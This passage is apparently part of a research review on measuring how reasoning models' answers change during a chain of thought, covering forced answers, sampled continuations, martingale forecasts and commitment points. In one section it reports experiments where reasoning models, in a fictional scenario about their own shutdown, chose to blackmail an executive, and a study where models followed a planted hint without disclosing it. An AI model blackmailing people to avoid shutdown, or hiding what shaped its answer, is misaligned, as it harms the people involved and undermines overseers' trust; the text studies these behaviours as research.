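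Another approach is to describe the structure of the chain. Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each chain into a tree of partial solutions, then label every move between them as a calculation, a check or a backtrack. On a set of mathematics problems, human reviewers judged 81 percent of these descriptions correct for R1 and 80 percent for QwQ-32B. Errors in the rest could make a real link between backtracking and changes in belief look weaker than it is.

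It is probably best to measure the belief at fixed intervals, say every 100 tokens, and label the checks and reversals afterwards. Averages by percentage of the chain also need care, because halfway through, the model may still be on its first attempt in one chain but checking its answer for the third time in another.

### What reinforcement learning should change

On questions that are hard for both kinds of model, reasoning-trained models should change their leading answer more often than prompted models, because reinforcement learning gives full reward to a chain that starts badly and recovers. Prompted models have learned largely from finished writing, which usually leaves out false starts.

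Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, proved a version of this argument for a very simple model, in which reasoning is a search for a path through a graph. The graph has W branches, only one of which leads to the target. Each branch has K links in a row, and each link consists of L parallel edges. A model that had only imitated the shortest correct paths never learned to back out of a wrong branch. At each link on the way back, one edge led towards the fork and L edges led back into the dead end, so the model's expected search time grew in proportion to W × L^K. A model rewarded for reaching the target, with a penalty for length, learned to back out, and its search time grew in proportion to W × K. With three branches, ten links and five edges per link, W × L^K is about 29 million and W × K is 30.

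The imitating model failed because its examples contained no dead ends. A base model that Wei and Kim trained on the rewarded model's paths also learned to backtrack efficiently, so we should expect more revision from distilled models too. Their proof concerns a simple model that chooses each move from its current position alone, so we cannot use it to predict how often R1 will revise. The prediction of more revision would fail if QwQ-32B changed its leading answer no more often than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on questions of equal difficulty. If QwQ-32B changed its answer more often but moved from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right, that would suggest instability rather than useful revision.

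Some leading answers should also lose their lead and later regain it, because only the last answer earns the reward and a model can explore an alternative and return without losing reward. Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning-trained models improve by trying more varied solutions, though each attempt is not necessarily more accurate. The text of the round-table chain moves between answers, but the measured belief may not. If the measured belief stayed on 720 while the text went through 240 and 480, that chain would count against the prediction. It would also count against the prediction if, in general, answers regained the lead no more often than they do when a researcher slightly rewords the request for an answer.

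A reasoning-trained model should keep writing for longer after its answer settles than a prompted one does. The *commitment point* is the step after which the forced answer no longer changes, and the text after it is the tail. The rewards that Guo and colleagues describe for R1-Zero include no length penalty, so the model loses no reward by checking again, and another check may occasionally catch a mistake. The prediction would fail if the tail took up no more of the chain than it does in the prompted version. Wei and Kim note that many open-source models are trained with a length penalty. If the lack of a penalty explains the longer tails, those models should have shorter ones.

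The model's confidence should better predict whether its answer is right as the chain proceeds. Checking earns more reward only if the model can tell a wrong candidate from a right one, so training should strengthen whatever internal signal makes this possible. To test this, we could calculate the AUC at several points in the chain. The AUC is how often a chain that ends in a right answer has higher confidence than one that ends in a wrong answer. The prediction would fail if the AUC stayed flat, or rose no more than in the prompted model. The last measurement should come before the chain states its final answer, because confidence may be near 100 percent after that in every chain. The prediction might fail because a wrong answer earns the same reward whether the model was hesitant or certain, so training may instead make the model more confident about everything.

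Written doubts such as "wait" should tend to occur near measured shifts in belief. The word became more frequent during R1-Zero's training, presumably because it often preceded corrections that led to a reward. Shifts need to be defined in advance. Boppana and colleagues used a change of 20 percent in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next, and looked for it within ten steps of a written doubt. The prediction would fail if shifts were no more common near doubts than elsewhere in similar chains. This prediction is less certain than the others, because training reinforces a useless "wait" in a successful chain as much as a useful one. The link may be weaker still in distilled models, which can copy the word without the shift in belief that accompanied it.

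Boppana and colleagues argue that reward does not favour brevity or clarity. If so, nothing in the reward makes a model disclose an answer as soon as it has one. This leads to a rival prediction, at least for easy questions, that chains should remain performative even after extensive reinforcement learning. It would count against this prediction if a model could answer some questions correctly without a chain, but its measured answer still formed gradually when it wrote one.

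A long tail fits both views, so it cannot help us choose between them. Both views could also be right, one for hard questions and the other for easy ones, which is roughly what Boppana and colleagues found. We should therefore report results for easy and hard questions separately, because averaging them could hide the difference.

### Other explanations for the same differences

Larger models start with more knowledge, so their answers may settle earlier regardless of how they were trained. Boppana and colleagues used probes to decode the final answer, and could do so earlier in full-size R1 than in smaller versions with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But the smaller versions were all distilled, while R1 was trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore varies both size and training, and separating their effects requires models of equal size.

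Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. A problem that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gets right half the time may be easy for QwQ-32B, which would then need to revise less. Researchers can compare the models twice, once on identical questions and once on questions chosen separately for each model so that their accuracies without a chain of thought are about equal. If QwQ-32B revises more in both comparisons, difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference.

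Longer chains give more chances to record a change that did not happen. If each measurement has a 1 percent chance of showing a false change, a chain with four measurements has about a 4 percent chance of showing at least one, while a chain with 200 has about an 87 percent chance. Using the same number of measurements for every chain removes this difference but leaves wider gaps between measurements in longer chains. Comparing chains by relative position can also mislead, because a tenth of R1's chain can be as long as a whole chain from GPT-4o.

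Reasoning-trained models may also do badly when they have to answer at once because they are seldom trained to do so, whereas instruction-tuned models have had more practice. If QwQ-32B gives a poor forced answer at the start and a good one at the end, it will seem to have updated a great deal, even if it leaned towards the right answer all along. This error favours the predicted result. Boppana and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their smaller distilled models, where forced answers were less accurate than probes. Qwen3-32B can be used to check for this error, because Alibaba trained it to answer both with and without a chain. If its first forced answer is much worse than its usual answer without a chain, the interruption is probably the cause.

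## Defining the belief and estimating it by sampling continuations

The answer a model gives when stopped could differ from the one it would reach by continuing, even if stopping did not disturb it. Zhou and colleagues define the *commitment* as the probability that the model is right if it has to answer now, and the *verdict* as the probability that its final answer is right if it continues. The commitment comes from forced answers and the verdict from the outcome forecast, counting only the correct option in both cases. This commitment differs from the commitment point, which a model can also reach with a wrong answer.

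Suppose two chains each have a 50 percent chance of ending in the right answer. If the model had to answer now, it would be right 75 percent of the time in the first chain and 25 percent of the time in the second. Stopping now would raise the chance of a right answer by 25 points in the first chain and lower it by 25 points in the second. The outcome forecasts alone can't distinguish the two chains, because both are 50 percent.

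The forced answer is closer to what we usually mean by someone's current opinion. The outcome forecast can be near 100 percent before the model has an answer, as it was for the Qwen models on arithmetic. Both are useful, but anyone who claims that a model updated its belief should say which one changed.

### Why an exact forecast has no predictable direction

An outcome forecast can change a great deal during a chain of thought, but its expected change at each step is zero. Suppose the forecast for option B is 60 percent, and in the next paragraph the model is equally likely to set up an equation or to guess. If it sets up an equation, 90 percent of its continuations end in B, and if it guesses, 30 percent do. The forecast will therefore rise or fall by 30 points, but its expected next value is the average of 90 and 30, which is still 60 percent.

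This is no accident of the numbers. Every continuation from the present point passes through one of the possible next steps, so the share that ends in B must be the average of the shares after each step, weighted by how likely the step is:

forecast now = sum over next steps of (probability of the step × forecast after it)

The right-hand side is the expected next forecast, so the forecast is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Repeating the argument at each step shows that the expected forecast at any later point also equals the present one. The proof assumes that the forecast is exact and takes account of everything written so far, and that the model continues under the same settings throughout, including temperature and token limit.

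The proof doesn't need the model to reason well, so a forecast without predictable drift is no evidence of sound reasoning. A model that chose its answers by writing a random word would have the same property. So would a model that regularly reasoned its way from right answers to wrong ones, because an exact forecast would already account for those errors. Zhou and colleagues show that the forecasts for the two chains described earlier could both stay at 50 percent until the answer appears, although stopping would help in one and hurt in the other. A steady forecast is therefore no evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

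The property also fails when we select chains by their final answer. In the example with the equation and the guess, three quarters of the chains that finish with B went through the equation, so their average forecast after that step is three quarters of 90 plus one quarter of 30, or 75 percent. This is up from 60, and it will reach 100 by the end. A graph of the probability of each chain's own eventual answer will therefore usually rise, even for a model that answers at random. The shape and timing of the rise are more informative than the rise itself.

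The commitment, unlike the exact forecast, can move predictably. At the end of the chain the current answer is the final answer, so the commitment and the verdict must meet there. It follows that

verdict now = commitment now + expected change in the commitment from now to the end

The 75 percent in the first example should fall by 25 points on average, and the 25 percent in the second should rise by 25. If reasoning helps, we would hope to see the commitment drift upward. This drift isn't irrational, because the commitment is the accuracy of a current best guess, which normally improves as a reasoner works. But predictable drift is a fault when the quantity is a stated degree of belief in a fixed claim, and the Martingale Score tests for drift of this kind.

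The martingale property is more useful as a check on tools for measuring belief. Zhou and colleagues trained probes to estimate the verdict from activations, then trained a small network to predict how the probes' readings would move next. The network had some success, which would have been impossible if the readings were exact forecasts. They could not establish whether the probes were inaccurate or whether the activations at a single point lacked information from earlier in the chain. Missing information alone would be enough to make the movements predictable. If someone hears that the chance of rain is 80 percent and then forgets it, their estimate may go back to 50 percent, and anyone who remembers the first figure can predict the fall.

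### A wrong hint that changed the forced answer but not the outcome

Zhou and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration that the two measurements can differ by inserting a false correction into chains of thought from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small distilled model. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. At each of 90 points where the model's forced answer was right, they added a sentence with a false statement that there was an error and a wrong answer presented as the correct one. In 60 cases, the wrong answer was one the model had given in other attempts at the problem. In the other 30, it was the correct whole number plus one.

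| | Forced answer right | Continuations ending right |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 100% (by selection) | 94.4% |
| With the hint | 32.2% | 93.6% |

When forced to answer immediately after the hint, the model gave the planted answer 64.4 percent of the time. When allowed to continue, it ended with that answer only 5 percent of the time. Forced answers alone would suggest that the model had abandoned a correct belief, and a rule that stopped the chain there would usually have produced the wrong answer. The outcome forecast would have shown almost no effect from the hint.

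One explanation is that the forced answer partly repeats whatever the text has just stated. When the inserted sentence expressed doubt but named no other answer, 91.7 percent of forced answers were still right, so most of the effect came from naming an answer. This could also happen without an inserted sentence, because R1 often writes down a candidate to test it, as it did with 240 and 480 in the round-table problem. An answer forced at that moment might be the candidate, and a researcher would count two changes of belief, to the candidate and back, when the model had only considered an alternative.

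The outcome forecast may also have stayed level because models tend to ignore text they would not have written themselves. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared handwritten insertions with sentences that the model had generated at the same point. In scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone, the handwritten sentences changed the decision much less. On mathematics problems, however, the model ignored only 9 percent of handwritten sentences, compared with 32 percent of its own. The mathematics result makes it less likely that the distilled model ignored the false correction. More probably, it took up the correction and then found that the planted answer was wrong.

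### How often continuing loses a right answer

Zhou and colleagues also studied chains that nobody had interfered with. They let the same model write up to 4,096 tokens on each problem and forced an answer every 512 tokens. For every chain with a correct forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens, they went back to the first such point and sampled four new continuations. This gave 379 starting points, chosen without regard to how the original chains had ended. Selecting chains that ended badly would have exaggerated the harm.

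Continuing the chain lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from 2.2 to 5.2. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points, and all four lost it at three. At the 12 points whose original chains had ended wrong, new continuations kept the right answer only 48 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent elsewhere. Whether the model loses a right answer therefore depends partly on the problem and not only on chance.

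Even a rule with access to the correct answers that stopped each chain at the best moment would have gained only 1.8 points with this model and 2.5 with the 7B version. Detecting harmful changes of mind perfectly would therefore help only slightly. The main practical benefit of stopping early is saving tokens.

The model was right at all 379 of these points, so they can only show losses. *VERS* (2026) started from points where four forced answers in a row had agreed, whether or not they were right. The median point came after about 540 tokens. Returning the settled answer was less accurate than letting the model continue from the same text. The model must therefore correct some mistakes after its answer seems to have settled, and four matching answers do not prove that it has passed its commitment point.

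### Chains that drop out of the average

Studies often plot accuracy against the amount of reasoning by forcing the model to answer at each length and averaging over the chains still running. This can make reasoning look harmful when it isn't. Suppose three of four chains have the right answer, and then two of those three finish. One right and one wrong chain remain, so accuracy among unfinished chains falls from 75 to 50 percent even though no answer has changed.

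To remove this effect, Zhou and colleagues split the change into two parts:

change in the average = change within the chains that remain + effect of the others finishing

Average accuracy for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that remained at each step improved by a total of 8.5 points, but finished chains, which were more often right, dropped out of the average and lowered it by 16.8. For the 7B version, a gain of 20.0 and a loss of 24.4 produced a fall of 4.4 points. Zhou and colleagues found both the gain and the loss in all eleven combinations of model and settings they tried. In a longer run, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the improvement was not statistically clear. All of these tests used mathematics problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the pattern holds for full-size R1.

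Graphs of confidence have the same problem. If easy questions finish first, average confidence among the remaining chains can fall even though the model has become more confident on every question. Following a fixed group of chains avoids this, as does carrying each finished chain's last measured belief forward to the end.

### Tracking every possible answer

The commitment and verdict count only the correct answer, so they cannot show a model moving from one wrong answer to another. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* estimates the whole outcome forecast. For each question, the model first writes one chain of up to 600 tokens at temperature 0.7. The researchers place checkpoints at the start of the chain, at every sixteenth token after that, and at the end. They sample 16 continuations from each checkpoint with the same settings. A program extracts the final answers and puts continuations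 with no readable answer into a separate category.

Earlier work often tracked only entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible answers. A model that gives 90 percent probability to the answer 12 and 10 percent to the answer 18 has the same entropy as one with the percentages reversed. A model could therefore change its leading answer and end with the same entropy it started with.

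The paper measures each chain's breadth, switching, movement and settling. For example, a chain might have four checkpoints at which the answer 12 has 75, 25, 75 and then 0 percent of the forecast, while the answer 18 has the rest.

| Measure | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | e raised to the power of the entropy, averaged over checkpoints | 1.6 |
| Switches | Number of times the leading answer changes | 3 |
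| Returns | Number of times an earlier leader regains the lead | 2 |
| Movement | Half the sum of all absolute changes in probability, added up over the chain | 1.75 |
| Directness | Distance between first and last forecast, divided by total movement | 0.43 |
| Settling | First checkpoint from which one answer keeps at least 80 percent | the last |

A breadth of 1 means one answer has all the probability, and a breadth of 2 is equivalent to two equally likely answers. The directness is low because the chain detoured back to 12. A chain that went straight from 75 percent to 0 would have a directness of 1. The paper calls its settling measure "commitment", but this measure differs from the commitment point because it uses continuations and an 80 percent threshold instead of forced answers.

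*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* applied these measures to sixteen models on three mathematical and one scientific question sets. Chains from the same model on the same question set varied more than the models' averages did. The standard deviation for settling was 0.32 of the chain's length within a model and question set, but 0.16 between models. A single average curve for each model would therefore hide most of the variation.

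The most accurate combinations of model and question set had narrower forecasts and fewer switches than average, and they settled earlier. A model that answers 95 percent of its attempts correctly must start with a narrow forecast and has little room to switch, so this pattern doesn't show that switching makes reasoning worse. To test whether revision helps, we would have to compare chains on questions with the same initial forecast.

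The paper calls a correct chain a "rescue" if the right answer did not lead at the start but did at the end, and a "detour success" if the right answer led, lost the lead and recovered it. In an "escape", the right answer leads at the start but not at the end. A model that uses its reasoning to correct poor first guesses should produce many more rescues than escapes.

However, the results provide little evidence about reasoning-trained models. Only one of the sixteen models writes chains in the style of R1, and it is a 7B distilled model, although the paper groups it with models trained by reinforcement learning. Because R1-style chains are long, many continuations probably reached the 600-token limit without an answer, and any revisions after that point would not have been measured.

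### Sampling error

Sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate. If an answer's true share is p and we sample N continuations, the typical error of the estimate is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

With p at 0.5 and N at 16, the standard error is 0.125. An answer that would appear in half of all continuations can easily appear in a quarter or three quarters of the sample. The error in the difference between two checkpoints is larger, about 0.18, so an apparent change of 20 percentage points could well be noise. With 100 continuations at each checkpoint, the error in the difference falls to 0.07, and a change of 20 points is fairly good evidence of a real change.

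Noise also creates false switches. If a forecast stays at 60 percent for one answer and 40 percent for another, the weaker answer comes out ahead in about 14 percent of samples of 16 continuations, and the two tie about as often. If a tie counts as a change in the set of leading answers, as it does in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, about 45 percent of the steps between checkpoints will show a switch. Noise inflates measured movement too. A forecast that stays at 50 percent will appear to move by about 14 points per step, which over 100 steps adds up to more movement than most real revisions would produce.

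A small sample, by contrast, underestimates breadth because it misses unlikely answers. An answer with a true share of 5 percent is absent from 44 percent of samples of 16. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), which also estimates entropy from 16 continuations, acknowledges this bias and includes a comparison with 32. When we compare checkpoints in one chain, the bias matters less if roughly the same number of answers remains possible, and more if many rare answers disappear along the way.

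A simple control is to sample two separate sets of continuations from the same checkpoint. Any difference between them must be noise, so the switching and movement between different checkpoints should exceed it. Studies should also report the checkpoint spacing, because closer spacing reveals more short-lived changes. Zhou and colleagues forced answers at intervals in 240 chains and counted the chains that had a right answer early but ended wrong. They found 5 when they forced an answer every 512 tokens and 7 when they forced one every 256.

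### The cost for a long chain

Continuations from early checkpoints have most of the chain still to write, while those from late ones are short. If continuations are about as long as the rest of the original chain, their average length is half of the whole. For an 8,000-token chain with 100 checkpoints and 16 continuations at each, the cost is

100 × 16 × 4,000 = 6.4 million tokens

That is 800 times the length of the chain, for one chain on one question. Measuring 200 questions this way would take 1.28 billion tokens, or 8 billion with 100 continuations instead of 16. By the same estimate, a 600-token chain with a checkpoint every 16 tokens needs only about 180,000 tokens. At a fixed spacing, doubling the length of the chain quadruples the number of tokens needed, because there are twice as many checkpoints and the continuations are twice as long.

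Starting with a coarse search uses fewer tokens. Sampling 16 continuations at each of 20 checkpoints would take about 1.3 million tokens and show roughly where the forecast moves. The researcher could then sample 100 new continuations at each of five points around the largest movement, which would take about 2 million more. The final estimate should use only the new continuations, because the first sample probably exaggerated the movement that led the researcher to choose those points.

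A single continuation per chain may be enough to study a group of chains rather than an individual one. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts each chain after a fixed fraction of its length and lets the model finish it again. The original answer reappears more often when it was right than when it was wrong. One continuation gives almost no information about the forecast in its own chain, but the average over many chains shows that right answers are generally more firmly established at the cut than wrong ones.

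### What resampling has found in longer chains

Sampling continuations from many points in a chain predates most reasoning-trained models. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-3.5, a prompted model. At each token, they sampled 30 continuations from every alternative with a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten alternatives. This took about a million tokens per chain, even though the chains were short. They found that the forecast changed abruptly at least once on 27 percent of grade-school mathematics questions and 43 percent of MMLU questions, but on none of a set of simple coin-flip puzzles.

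One question required the model to identify an American actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, had the highest probability in the forecast until the model wrote "Mia", the first name of another actress, Mia Sara. Nearly all the probability then moved to the wrong answer. The model had picked one plausible token over another without finding any evidence for Mia Sara, and the rest of the text followed from that token. An abrupt change in the outcome forecast can therefore be an accident of sampling, and a study that counts such changes as updates should check the text at that point.

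Bigelow and colleagues remark that a person who says the wrong word by accident is unlikely to change the story to fit it. Training that rewards recovery from mistakes should make models more like that person. The hint experiment offers some evidence for this, since even a small distilled model usually recovered from a false statement in its own chain. A direct test would repeat the token-level experiment on prompted and reasoning-trained versions of the same model, to see whether single tokens have less lasting effects in the reasoning-trained version.

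Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared forced answers with continuations in much longer chains by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At every sentence they sampled 100 forced answers and 100 continuations. By the estimate above, the continuations take roughly 30 million tokens per chain.

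Forced answers changed most after sentences in which the model carried out a calculation, while the outcome forecast changed most after sentences in which it made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including by backtracking. This makes sense if a plan largely determines which calculations will follow. The forecast would then change when the model chooses an approach, and the forced answer would change later, when the model uses that approach to calculate a number.

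In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first proposed 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that ended correctly declined. In sentence 13 the model set out to convert the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. Forced answers did not show this rise, presumably because the model had not yet done the conversion and could give only the wrong answer. Later it obtained 419,430 in decimal and 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20, rechecked both calculations and explained the error.

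This is probably the clearest case so far of a chain that overturns an initial answer and shows how. But it is one chain from a distilled model, on a problem chosen because the model often got it wrong. The decision to convert to decimal may also have been partly luck, like the choice of "Mia", though here the later text gave evidence for the new answer.

Macar and colleagues extended the method to four larger reasoning models, including R1-0528, an updated version of R1. They used 20 chains per model and 100 continuations per sentence, which shows that resampling at every sentence is possible even for a model as large as R1-0528 if the number of chains is small. In their fictional scenario, an AI assistant reads emails about its coming shutdown and about the private affair of the executive responsible for it. All the chosen chains ended in blackmail.

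To measure a sentence's effect, Macar and colleagues removed it and kept resampling until its idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the chain. They did this because the models often made the same point again a few lines after the removed sentence. Statements about self-preservation may sound like the reason for choosing blackmail, but they were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose it. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence.

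They also tested whether a chain written under the influence of a hint would still influence the answer once the hint was removed. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions and added that a professor favoured a certain wrong option. They selected 40 questions where the hint made that option at least 10 points more common, and for each took a chain that chose the option without mentioning the hint. They cut the chain after each sentence, placed the first part under the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations.

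The model chose the wrong option more often when given more of the hinted chain, even though the hint itself had been removed. The share usually rose gradually instead of jumping at a particular sentence. Some rise was inevitable because every selected chain ended with the hinted option, so the gradual shape is more informative than the rise itself. If the model had fixed its answer at the start and written an obviously bad argument for it, the same model without the hint should have corrected the flaws and moved away from that answer. Instead, it tended to continue from the biased text. The hinted model also wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often, so the hint seems to have worked partly by making the model less likely to reconsider.

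Macar and colleagues describe this as real but biased reasoning, in which hidden information influences many small choices about what to recall and check. Such hints fail to change the model's answer more than 80 percent of the time, which supports this interpretation, since a model that merely justified the suggested answer would follow the hint more often. But the 40 questions were all ones where the hint had worked, so they show how a hint works when it succeeds and may not represent how the model treats hints in general.

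## Stopping the chain and forcing an answer

Forcing an answer takes far fewer tokens than sampling continuations, because the model writes only the answer each time. For 100 points in a long chain, it may write a thousand tokens instead of several million, so researchers can test every sentence in thousands of chains.

### The procedure

Lanham and colleagues cut a prompted model's chain and asked for its answer. With a reasoning-trained model there is one more thing to do. These models write the chain inside a thinking block, and a special marker at the end of the block tells the model to begin its reply. The procedure is therefore:

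1. Let the model write a complete chain and divide it into steps, such as sentences.
2. Keep the text up to the end of one step and delete the rest.
3. Add the marker that closes the thinking block.
4. Add an answer stem, the opening words of a reply, so that the next token has to be the answer.
5. Read the probability that the model gives each option as the next token.
6. Repeat this after every step, and once with an empty chain.

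For multiple-choice questions, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used a stem that opens an answer field in a structured format, leaving only the letter to fill in. Boppana and colleagues took the model's scores for the four letters and converted them into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of A = e^(score of A) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over A, B, C and D)

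Suppose we stop the coat chain halfway and the scores are 2 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C and D. The probabilities are 25 percent for A, 68 percent for B and about 3 percent each for C and D. A single pass gives the whole distribution, without the sampling error of an outcome forecast.

This formula always produces four numbers that add up to one, even if the model gave the four letters a combined probability of only 5 percent and gave the rest to words that would continue the reasoning. The letters' original total is worth recording, because a low total means the model was unlikely to answer in the requested form at that point.

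This method is harder to use on questions without fixed options. Datta and colleagues used only mathematics problems whose answer is a single token, and recorded the most probable token at each cut. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* let the model write up to 64 tokens and compared answers with software that recognises 3/2 and 1.5 as equal. But its confidence measure depended on the first token of the answer. If the final answer is 49 and the current guess is 420, both may begin with the token "4", and the model will seem to favour 49 before it does. The paper excluded the affected chains, which were about 9 percent of all chains but 57 percent of those that Google's Gemma 4 wrote on AIME 2025.

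### Counting changes of answer

The cuts produce a sequence of leading answers, one for each step. Datta and colleagues call any change between neighbouring steps a switch. The last switch leads to the commitment point, where the forced answer stops changing. They also counted brief flips, in which the leading answer changes for up to three steps and then changes back.

Suppose seven cuts give A, A, B, A, B, B, B. The sequence has three switches and two overlapping brief flips, A–B–A and B–A–B. The model may really have changed its answer only once, with some wavering on the way. *Hold-for-k smoothing* removes the wavering by accepting a new answer only when it has appeared at k steps in a row, and keeping the old answer until then. With k equal to 2, one switch remains:

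| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | A | A | B | A | B | B | B |
| After smoothing | A | A | A | A | A | B | B |

Here the commitment point moves from step 5 to step 6, because the rule counts a change only after it is confirmed. Smoothing can also move the commitment point much earlier by removing a flip near the end. In the sequence A, A, B, B, B, A, B, smoothing moves it from step 7 to step 4.

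Smoothing can also hide real corrections. If a model answers A for six steps and B only at the seventh, the smoothed sequence is A throughout, although the model's actual answer is B. This is realistic, since prompted models on algebra problems often reached their answer in the last sentence or two. Studies should report both the raw and smoothed sequences, along with the probabilities.

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) instead places the commitment point at the first step where the forced answer is correct, even if later forced answers are wrong. If B is correct in the table above, that is step 3, compared with step 5 for the last switch and step 6 after smoothing. When a chain ends with the right answer, the text after this commitment point is at least as long as the text after the last switch.

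### How often the answer changes in Qwen3 and gpt-oss

Datta and colleagues cut chains after every sentence in four Qwen3 models and in gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of gpt-oss-120b. In their main result, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32 percent of queries. When it did, it wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

These averages combine four very different tasks. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro and had four options each. In the search task, the model wrote a query for a search engine, and two queries counted as the same answer if a separate model rated them nearly identical in meaning. In the tool task, the model picked one tool from a list. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

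| Task | Chains with a switch, raw | Chains with a switch, smoothed | Switches per chain, raw | Switches per chain, smoothed | Tokens after last switch, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41% | 33% | 3.6 | 0.6 | 867 |
| Mathematics | 81% | 77% | 7.2 | 1.6 | 1,193 |
| Search query | 47% | 37% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 107 |
| Tool choice | 2% | 1% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 856 |

The claim that models decide early fits tool choice very well but mathematics badly. On mathematics problems, the answer changed in more than three quarters of chains, even after smoothing. The right tool was presumably usually obvious from the request. If so, the thousand tool queries lower the overall share of chains with a changed answer but provide little evidence about reasoning.

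The 760 tokens are close to the simple average of the last column. That column must leave out chains without a switch, because all their text would count as coming after the decision. The tool-choice figure therefore comes from only about a dozen chains, but it has the same weight in the average as the figure for nearly 400 mathematics chains.

Early answers were often wrong. Without the chain, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple choice and 60 on mathematics. The chain must therefore have corrected the answer to at least 15 in every 100 multiple-choice questions. The smoothed answer changed on 33 in every 100, so at least two in five of the chains in which it changed ended in a correction.

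Datta and colleagues also tested harder questions, where the smoothed answer changed in 56 percent of chains on GPQA Diamond and 73 percent on AIME 2026. On AIME, 16 percent of the reasoning tokens came after the last switch in the raw answer and 33 percent after the last switch in the smoothed answer, so smoothing roughly doubled the share of tokens that appeared wasted.

The gpt-oss-20b results cover two reasoning-effort settings, medium and high. On mathematics, the smoothed answer changed in 87 percent of chains at medium effort and 85 percent at high effort, but the text after the last switch grew from 467 tokens to 1,438, or from 28 to 52 percent of the chain. Much of the additional reasoning at high effort therefore seems to have come after the answer had settled, as we would expect if the model had more room to check.

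### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* looked for the sentence at which confidence rises most. It used gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The researchers sampled 16 chains per question from gpt-oss-20b and 8 from the other models. After every sentence they closed the thinking block, added "Therefore, the final answer is" and recorded the model's confidence. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest increase:

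increase at step i = confidence after step i − confidence after step i − 1

In gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, confidence was mostly close to either its starting level or its final level, and one sentence typically accounted for most of the rise. Across 3,119 chains, the largest increase was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95 percent interval 4.3 to 4.9).

The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma 4 reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the chain's tokens, depending on the question set, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43 to 68 percent. In every chain studied, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its initial and final levels. The paper calls the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

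These percentages do not show that Gemma 4 solves problems faster. If the boundary is at 15 percent, the model could have found the answer quickly, or found it at an ordinary pace and then checked it for a very long time. Comparing how many tokens each model uses before the boundary on the same questions would show which explanation is right.

Before the boundary, the model often gave other answers when forced to respond. The researchers recorded a *mid-guess* whenever the forced answer differed from the final one and the model's confidence in it was above that midpoint. About 41 percent of gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500 had at least one mid-guess. The median length was 428 tokens for chains with none and 904 for chains with two or more. Two chains on the same problem also tended to share their mid-guesses. The median ratio of shared mid-guesses to distinct mid-guesses across both chains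 was 0.71.

This is some of the best evidence from forced answers that a reasoning-trained model revises its answer during a chain of thought. The repetition makes random noise an unlikely explanation, but different chains could share a guess because they share an intermediate result, which the model never took for the answer. Most solutions to the coat problem produce 120 along the way, and a model forced to answer at that point may give 120. Zhou and colleagues' planted corrections had much the same effect on forced answers. Telling a rejected answer from an intermediate result would require reading the text around each mid-guess.

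### Which chains were left out

The researchers excluded questions the model already answered correctly without a chain, and any chain in which confidence in the correct answer rose by less than half. They did this to study cases where the chain mattered. Every remaining chain therefore contained a large rise, so the finding that confidence rises a lot is partly a result of this selection.

The filter lowers the estimate of wasted text because it excludes questions the model answered correctly at the start, where much of the chain may have been unnecessary. Including these questions would move the average commitment point earlier. Boppana and colleagues' "New World Order" example would probably have been excluded for this reason. The filter also favours chains that end with the right answer, so the results are weaker evidence about models that settle firmly on a wrong one.

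Another problem with the definition is that every sequence of numbers has a largest increase. If confidence rose from 10 to 90 percent in nearly equal steps, the procedure would still report a commitment boundary at whichever step was slightly larger than the rest. The ratio of 4.6 is good evidence that the steps were not nearly equal, since nearly equal steps would give a ratio close to 1. But it comes from one model on one question set, and a similar ratio for Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B would make the general claim much stronger.

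Even a high ratio doesn't prove that a single sentence did the work. Probabilities can jump when the evidence builds up steadily. Suppose the odds in favour of an answer start at 1 to 150, and each of three sentences multiplies them by 30:

| | Start | After sentence 1 | After sentence 2 | After sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1 to 150 | 1 to 5 | 6 to 1 | 180 to 1 |
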